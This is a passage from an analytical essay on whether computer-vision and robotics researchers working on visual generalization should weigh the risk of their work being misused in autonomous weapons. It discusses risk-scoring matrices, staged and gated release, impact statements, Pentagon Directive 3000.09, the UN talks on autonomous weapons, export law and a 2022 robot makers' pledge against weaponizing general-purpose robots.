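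Neither result comes from a robot. The closest later evidence on control is the simulated driving study by Jones and colleagues, which found a link between classifying photographs well and coping with bad weather. That fits the pattern in the first row. But KAGE-Bench shows that a policy can be capable without being robust, since policies that had mastered the game in full colour almost always failed when the colour was removed. A correlation across many models also doesn't show that a particular method for improving robustness will raise general capability.

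Ren and colleagues note that early research on image corruptions used measures that controlled for general accuracy, and that later researchers moved away from them. The generalization gap partly controls for a policy's general performance, but buyers care about how well the policy performs after the shift, whatever the reason. Researchers who want attention have a reason to report that figure first.

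Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend separating robustness gains from general capability gains, but this accounting can miss a method's contribution to misuse. Suppose a method doubles a drone's success rate in fog and leaves its success rate in clear air unchanged. Measurements on ordinary tasks would show a gain in robustness and no change in general capability. Yet the drone's operator would succeed twice as often in fog, whether the task was helpful or harmful. Here the safety gain and the contribution to misuse are the same improvement, so measuring robustness separately from capability cannot distinguish them.

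The findings of Ren and colleagues also support the other side of the argument. If natural robustness improves mainly as vision models get better overall, then a specialised paper on robustness adds little to either safety or the risk of misuse. Those who train and release general vision models would have the most reason to weigh the consequences, and many of them do not think of themselves as robustness researchers.

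Hendrycks is an author of all three papers, so they are not three independent judgments. They show how one group moved from naming robustness as a safety problem to asking whether a given measure of it adds anything. Their conclusion about labels is still persuasive. Calling a project "safety" or "capability" doesn't reveal who will use it, so researchers cannot use the label as an excuse to ignore that question.

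### The price of caution

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) warns about both the weapons and the likely reaction to them. Autonomous weapons reduce the number of soldiers an attacking country loses. The paper argues that this makes starting a war politically easier and could make wars more frequent, even if the weapons harm no more civilians than conventional ones do. More accurate vision would not solve this problem, because total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. Similarly, total crashes can rise when cars drive more miles, even if there are fewer crashes per mile.

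Lawful weapons that work exactly as intended could still make the world more violent. This argument is about incentives and is supported by history and military plans, but nobody has measured the effect. If it is right, a researcher who weighs only misuse leaves out an important harm.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues nevertheless oppose restrictions on basic AI research. They argue that the methods a ground robot needs to move, detect people and fire already exist and extend work on driverless cars and computer vision. The software is cheap and has spread worldwide, and the robots need only modest computers. They conclude that restrictions would damage science without containing the weapons. They cite US visa bans on some Chinese scientists and the Cold War expulsion from the United States of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who went on to lead China's rocket programme.

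Their proposals are narrower. They want governments to regulate explicit weapons research and military datasets, and universities to oversee military funding as closely as many already oversee industry funding. They also want institutions to caution researchers against efforts to turn their work into weapons. None of this conflicts with premise 5, because a researcher can think about misuse without supporting secrecy, and these researchers plainly think about it.

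They expect the quality and scope of military datasets to be the main limit on autonomous weapons, so they prefer to protect the data and leave the research open. This argument is harder to apply to visual generalization, because progress there reduces the need for new data. It would therefore loosen the limit their policy relies on, especially for groups that cannot label footage the way Ukraine's army does.

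Their claim of futility is also stronger for published methods than for future ones, because nobody can recall code that thousands of people have downloaded. A new method could still make a difference, especially if it solves a problem that existing code does not.

Holding back also does more immediate harm, because better vision could prevent some accidents. Suppose a new method would prevent one injury a year for every 100,000 cars that use it. A year's delay would then leave 32 more people injured across a fleet the size of the 3.2 million Tesla vehicles under investigation. Those injuries are as foreseeable as any misuse, so a team that lists possible attacks but omits the crashes has an incomplete assessment of the risks.

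However, claims of benefit should meet the same standard of evidence as claims of harm. The 32 people benefit only if a method that works in a simulator also works on the road and the carmaker adopts it. Doubts about these same conditions weaken premise 4. Researchers often call the route from their work to safer cars obvious and the route to weapons speculative, although both may depend on the same untested steps.

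The time lost to caution also depends on what it involves. If weighing misuse takes ten hours for each of 1,000 papers, the total is about five working years of researchers' time. That is substantial, but far less than the whole field would lose in a year's delay. Whether weighing misuse is worthwhile depends on how often it changes a decision.

### What impact statements achieve

The main evidence on whether robustness researchers should weigh misuse comes from a 2020 NeurIPS requirement that authors write a statement about the broader impact of their work. NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2021. According to NeurIPS (2021), dozens of researchers helped develop it, along with experts in AI ethics, and the organisers borrowed from existing reproducibility checklists and guidance in neighbouring fields. Authors no longer need a separate section on broader impacts, but they should still consider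 them.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* sorts the impacts that authors described into themes. Some were social, such as effects on privacy, labour and the environment. Others were technical qualities, including accuracy, efficiency, and robustness and reliability. Listing technical qualities as impacts is a particular problem for work on visual generalization, because an author who gives robustness as the social benefit of a robustness method has only restated the result, without saying whom it helps or which machine it affects.

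The study suggests that a conference that wants authors to reflect could show them how to get from a technical contribution to its consequences for society. An author whose method works in fog, for example, might write that it could reduce road collisions and that it could let drones find people in worse weather. Two sentences on these consequences would tell a reader more than a general warning about "safety and misuse".

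But a study of what authors wrote cannot show whether writing it changed what they did. Authors may make all their decisions first and complete the form just before the deadline. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes the checklist partly as a way to avoid mistakes that could lead to rejection. An author who uses it for that purpose will look for an acceptable answer and may not reflect at all. NeurIPS already runs randomized experiments on its review process. It could give some authors detailed guidance early in a project, then compare the data, code and models they choose to release with those released by authors who received only the usual form. Such a trial would test the practical value of weighing misuse much better than collecting more statements would.

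If requiring researchers to write a paragraph about the consequences of their work had disappointing results, that would count mainly against the requirement. Researchers could still have a duty to think about those consequences.

### The strongest case on each side

The best case for premise 5 is that researchers should use judgment about misuse while remaining free to publish. They know better than most outsiders what a method needs in order to work, which machines it could suit, and whether a released model would save a user months of labelling. They also make some choices that nobody can reverse, such as whether to post a trained detector of people. They don't need to predict a specific attack to see that such a model differs from a game with a purple background. The argument that someone else would have done the work anyway doesn't excuse them, since it reduces the benefits they claim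 as much as the harms. A few hours of thought is worthwhile if it occasionally leads a team to test a different task or withhold the one component that a careless user would want.

The best case against a duty to weigh misuse starts with how little a typical paper contributes to it. The methods closest to the published warnings have no demonstrated use in weapons, and armies can retrain their models on local footage instead. Researchers who study simulated robots may know nothing about policing or war, so their forecasts could be little better than guesses. Across thousands of papers, the duty may produce stock sentences that hide the few cases worth attention. It could also discourage work that prevents accidents and encourage governments to treat ordinary science as a security threat. On this view, responsibility belongs with those who decide how the technology is used, such as the company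 that removes a driver, the ministry that buys a drone, or the commander who launches it.

This second case succeeds against requiring an in-depth misuse analysis of every paper. It is much less convincing against a duty that grows with how directly the work could lead to misuse and how useful the team's release is. KAGE-Bench would need only a few minutes of analysis under such a duty. A team about to release a model that finds people at night, in any weather and without retraining would need to spend much longer, and could not reasonably answer that its work is only about robustness.

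## What weighing misuse would involve in practice

To think harder about releases that are easier to misuse, researchers need a way to identify them. Biologists and nuclear scientists get help from governments, which decide who may do some kinds of research and where. bioRxiv and medRxiv, which host biology and medical papers before peer review, also screen submissions for material that could endanger health or security. Roboticists have no such screening and little guidance, as Righetti and Boulanin complained in January 2026, and few of them learn about dual-use risks at university.

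Righetti and Boulanin find this troubling because robots are easier to turn into weapons. Only a few well-resourced actors, such as states, can make a nuclear or biological weapon, but almost anyone with enough motivation can assemble a crude mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts. In a shorter article for IEEE Spectrum, they conclude that misuse of open robotics is probably more likely to cause harm than misuse of nuclear or biological research. They may be right about likelihood, but an engineered disease could kill millions of people and an improvised drone only a handful, so the comparison doesn't show that robotics needs rules as strict as biology's. Robotics research would also be harder to screen, because a method that copes with fog contains nothing dangerous in itself, whereas a biologist can look for particular pathogens and techniques.

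### Estimating the risk of a release

Righetti and Boulanin adapt a standard procedure from risk management. Researchers first ask how likely misuse is, which depends on several things:

- **Maturity.** A theoretical paper takes far more work to misuse than a tested software package.
- **Form of release.** Code in a public repository reaches more people than a paper behind a paywall, and undocumented code may defeat even an expert.
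- **Expertise.** Some work is usable only by specialists, and some by anybody who can follow instructions.

Righetti and Boulanin then judge how severe the harm would be by whom it would affect, whether it would happen once or repeatedly, how wide an area it would cover, and whether the misuse would cause it directly. For example, they rate drone flight software as a higher risk than an open-source surgical robot. Someone could hurt a person with either, but the software is easier to misuse and a drone can cause harm at a distance.

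Visual generalization matters to the expertise criterion because it can reduce the skill needed to misuse a model. Righetti and Boulanin warn that models become more "misuse-ready" as they come to work across many robot bodies and sensors, since a new user has less engineering to do. Similarly, a vision model that works in unfamiliar places without retraining removes a step that a small group might be unable to perform. The better a model generalizes, the higher its likelihood score should be, even if nothing else about the release changes.

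Righetti and Boulanin offer an example of a risk matrix that combines the two estimates. Likelihood and severity each get a score from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and the product is the risk. A score of 1 to 3 is low and may need no action, 4 to 6 is medium and calls for measures to reduce the risk, and 6 to 9 is high and calls for drastically reducing the risk or avoiding it altogether. The medium and high bands overlap at 6, which the grid labels as high. The grid also labels 3 as medium, although the caption puts it in the low band. The correct response is therefore unclear in four of the nine cells, the two that contain a 3 and the two that contain a 6.

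An editor could fix those slips. A deeper problem is that the matrix multiplies ranks, which can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the three levels of likelihood stand for probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50%, and the three levels of severity for 1, 10 and 1,000 people hurt. An unlikely disaster then has an expected toll of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 people, and a likely minor harm has an expected toll of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Both score 3. A medium risk of medium harm has an expected toll of 0.1 × 10 = 1 person but scores 4, so the matrix ranks it above the disaster, whose expected toll is ten times as large. Researchers who use the matrix for anything serious should write down the probabilities and numbers of people they have in mind, as well as the ranks.

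### Three releases scored

Three hypothetical releases can be scored for the likelihood and severity of misuse. The first is a benchmark built on a two-dimensional game. The second is a training method published with code that runs in a simulator. The third is a documented software package that lets a drone navigate by camera in unfamiliar light, which a hobbyist could install in an afternoon. The likelihood score is 1 if the chance of misuse within five years is below 1%, 2 if it is between 1% and 20%, and 3 if it is higher. The severity score is 1 if misuse would physically hurt nobody, 2 if it would hurt up to ten people, and 3 if it would hurt more.

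The assessor still has to decide whether to count the *total harm* done by people who used the release, including harm they would have done anyway, or only the *added harm* that would not have occurred without the release.

| Release | Total harm (likelihood × severity) | Added harm (likelihood × severity) |
|---|---|---|
| Game benchmark | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Training method with simulation code | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
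| Drone navigation package | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The benchmark gets a severity of 3 for total harm because developers who had used it could build a weapon that hurts many people, even if the benchmark barely helped them. Its added harm is close to zero. The training method's low score in the last column assumes that a builder could get similar robustness from local images or a general vision model. The package gets a medium score in that column because it would make up for data and skill that a small group lacks. Its score isn't high because other open flight software already exists, and armed groups have used some of it.

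Both columns put the releases in the same order, but they lead to different responses. The training method needs no action under one column and possibly drastic action under the other. Only the package calls for precautions under both. If an assessor put the chance of added harm from the training method at 1.1% instead of 0.9%, its score would double to 4 and move from low to medium, but nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely.

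Added harm is the better measure for a team deciding about its own release, while a funder or conference making rules for the field should look at the combined harm from all releases. Neither measure has good data. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that a professional body record actual cases of people misusing robotics research, including which technology they used and for what. Such a record would improve these scores more than a finer matrix would.

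The matrix also leaves out benefits, which Righetti and Boulanin would weigh separately. For example, a rescue service might use the drone package to find lost walkers in fog. Righetti and Boulanin acknowledge that people will disagree about how to balance benefits against risks, because a company that sells drones, a lost walker and somebody living under drone attack have different interests. They therefore recommend that assessors consult people with different views and publish their reasons. This process seems proportionate for the drone package, though it would be excessive for the game benchmark.

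### Choosing how to release it

A team that finds a serious risk can publish some of its work and withhold the rest. Righetti and Boulanin describe openness as a continuum.

Open publication places no burden on honest users and lets them check the results, which matters in a field where many findings rest on a few training runs. There are no restrictions to enforce, but publication can't be undone. Publishing openly is clearly right for the game benchmark and probably right for the training method.

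Withholding details is the easiest option for a team to carry out alone, although an editor or reviewer could also ask for it. Righetti and Boulanin cite a paper on the misuse of AI for drug discovery that left out problematic details. In robotics, withholding details would often hinder reviewers more than people seeking to misuse the method. Suppose the inventors of a method like Latent Space Perturbation kept its best noise strength secret. A competent engineer could find a good value by trying ten, while a reviewer with less time could no longer tell whether the published gain was real. Withholding is more effective when the missing part took months to make, such as a large set of labelled images or a trained detector.

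In a staged release, developers publish a limited version and see what people do with it before they publish more, as OpenAI did with its language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The developers control the timing, and honest users have to wait longer. But waiting is informative only if somebody would notice misuse. Developers can't monitor a drone package the way a company can monitor a language model it hosts, because the package runs on machines they have no access to. If five cases of misuse occur in six months and outsiders detect each with a probability of 10%, the chance of learning of any is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Six months without a detected case would therefore be poor evidence that the full drone package was safe.

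Verifying users could do more for the package. The developers, or the company hosting the files, would ask applicants who they are and what they plan to do. Firms that make synthetic genes already do this, and Righetti and Boulanin propose the same for high-risk code. Checks would be less effective for software, because an approved user can copy a file for anyone, whereas a gene-synthesis firm ships a physical product and can check each order. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 20 of whom mean harm, and the checks turn away 80% of those 20 and 3% of everybody else. The checks would refuse 16 dangerous applicants and about 300 honest ones, but any of the four dangerous applicants who got through could post the software online. The honest people refused are likely to be those without a university or company behind them. Whoever runs the checks must also decide what to do about soldiers, since a blanket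 rule would either exclude an army defending its own country or admit armies that attack civilians.

A licence can forbid some uses without restricting who may download the work. In their IEEE Spectrum article, Righetti and Boulanin argue that breaking such terms would give the owner grounds to revoke access, refuse updates, or sue. This could deter a company with customers and money to lose, but it wouldn't deter a gang, and academics are unlikely to sue a foreign army. The problems for honest users are mostly legal. The standard definition of open-source software does not allow limits on the field of use, so a restricted package may be impossible to combine with other open code, and cautious companies may avoid it even for harmless products.

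A powerful customer can also resist a developer's restrictions. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon responded with unprecedented coercive measures, and describes a policy of requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A small robotics firm that tried to restrict a military customer could expect to have less bargaining power than Anthropic.

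Developers can also build limits into the product, such as software that stops a drone from flying in certain areas. Righetti and Boulanin list this as an option. Such limits work better in a locked device than in open code, where a user can delete them.

For the drone package, the most sensible approach may be to publish the paper and the test results but give the trained model only to users who pass checks. The checks will eventually fail, but they would still delay misuse and stop people who are looking for an easy option. Applying the same measures to the training method would be nearly as burdensome and give much less protection.

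### Who would make researchers do it

Few researchers will score their releases if nobody asks them to, so Righetti and Boulanin propose four changes to the field.

The least controversial proposal is to discuss dual-use risks in ordinary robotics courses, for instance while students design a robot, rather than in a separate ethics course, which students tend to see as unrelated to engineering. A university can do this without anyone else's agreement.

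They also want institutions to reward risk assessment. Funders could require it, journals could ask reviewers to examine it, and professional societies could provide checklists or give awards. Awards would be easy to introduce, while mandatory assessments would need a consensus that may be hard to reach. The experience of NeurIPS suggests some caution about mandates, since authors can end up treating a required statement as a form to fill in at the last minute.

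The proposal most likely to meet resistance is moderating high-risk material. Preprint servers, conferences and journals would screen papers, and repositories would restrict some code. Professional bodies could sort research into levels of risk, as biologists do with laboratories. Low-risk work would face no screening, medium-risk work some, and high-risk work further precautions, while the main venues would refuse unacceptable applications. Righetti and Boulanin recognise that a laboratory, company or government could use such a system as a pretext for withholding its research, and want clear rules against that. Screening would also work unevenly, since it would constrain academics who need to publish at a conference but would not stop somebody from posting a weapon design on a website.

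Finally, Righetti and Boulanin want the field to agree on red lines, or uses of robots that are off-limits. They expect this to be difficult and suggest that individuals and companies start by setting terms for their own work. Such terms could apply in every country, but the two concede that the terms may lack the legal force to hold violators to account.

Volunteers would have to do a lot under these proposals. One argument for the proposals is that a public backlash might otherwise lead governments to write clumsy rules that harm open science. So far, the rules governments have written or discussed mostly leave research alone.

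### Rules on weapons

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It uses the definition of an autonomous weapon system given earlier and sets up reviews by senior officials (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

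The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires evidence that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions. A drone that recognises tanks only in sunshine should have trouble meeting that requirement. The rule protects civilians from careless deployment, but it also gives developers of lawful weapons a reason to want the visual generalization methods that researchers are publishing.

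According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memorandum as a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. People still disagree on the definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a modest update, while CSIS wants to go further and treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. Officials might then have to review a vision package that the Pentagon planned to use for targeting even before anyone had attached it to a drone.

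Congress could make parts of the directive harder to change. A defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its use of such systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to have the new command in initial operation by 1 October 2027, and that its planners say the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation in time.

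International rules are further away. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and agreed on some general principles in 2019. They held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Because the parties decide by consensus, a single country can block an agreement.

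In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces how the text changed over the last night of the UN talks. An early proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning, the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with no mention of whether it would be binding. Russia still objected. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies report the same outcome. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" while allowing that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

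Supporters of a treaty may now look for another forum, where no single state has a veto. A treaty agreed there could bind the countries that joined, but the largest military powers might stay out. Even a strong treaty would probably cover what armies build and use, but not a paper on recognising vehicles in fog. That is reasonable for state weapons, since a commander knows the target and a researcher doesn't. It gives much less protection against criminals or armed groups that ignore treaties.

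### Export law and published research

Export controls apply earlier, when technology crosses a border, and can cover software and know-how as well as goods. But the US Export Administration Regulations do not apply to most technology and software that anyone may obtain and pass on freely, or to research that researchers intend and are free to publish. EU Regulation 2021/821 has similar exemptions for material in the public domain and for basic scientific research, which it defines as work not mainly aimed at a practical goal. A general study of why policies fail when colours change might count as basic research. A project to make a drone's detector work in snow probably wouldn't, although its results could still qualify for the public-domain exemption once published.

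The first publication of sensitive work is a harder case in Europe. In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier obtain an export licence before publishing experiments on a bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, though an appeal court later set the ruling aside on procedural grounds. Research on visual generalization is unlikely to need a licence, because export control lists mostly describe particular hardware and functions, and robustness to lighting isn't one of them.

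China keeps its own catalogue of controlled technologies, and added some AI technologies to it in 2020. Exporters need a licence for those classed as restricted.

The US and EU exemptions protect science, and a law without them would be nearly impossible to enforce, because nobody can stop a published file at a border. But they can put a greater legal burden on a team that chooses a more careful release option from those above. If a team posts its drone package for everyone, the package counts as published, and US export law will usually no longer apply. If the team instead checks its users and forbids them to pass the files on, the package is not legally published, and the team may have to find out whether each user is in an embargoed country or on a list of prohibited buyers.

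Governments could remove this penalty by giving a simple general licence to teams with approved user checks. That would cost little and affect only the few releases that need checks.

### The manufacturers' pledge

Companies that sell robots can set conditions that a research team cannot, because they have contracts with their customers and often control their robots' software updates. In October 2022, six of them (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) published an open letter against putting weapons on general-purpose robots. They promised not to do it or help others do it, and called on governments to regulate it. Boston Dynamics also forbids customers from arming its robots.

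Righetti and Boulanin call this effort "very narrow in scope". The letter concerns general-purpose robots that can move around, such as four-legged machines, and none of the six mainly makes the small drones that do most of the damage in Ukraine. It contains no objection to weapons that governments already use. It also provides for no inspections or penalties, so outsiders learn of a possible breach only if an armed robot appears in public.

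In May 2024, Chinese state television showed soldiers on an exercise in Cambodia with robot dogs carrying rifles. News reports identified the machines as Unitree's, but the company has denied selling to the Chinese military. Both could be true, since an army can buy a robot from a dealer and attach the gun itself. A manufacturer's promise to review customers' plans is weakest against this kind of resale.

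Open Robotics has a different difficulty because it has no say over how others use the software it has given away. It is closely associated with ROS, a widely used set of open-source robot software, and developers of military robots have their own version, ROS-M. The open licence allows this even if the company keeps the promise it signed about the products it sells. Most researchers who publish a method for seeing in the dark also have no say over how it is used.
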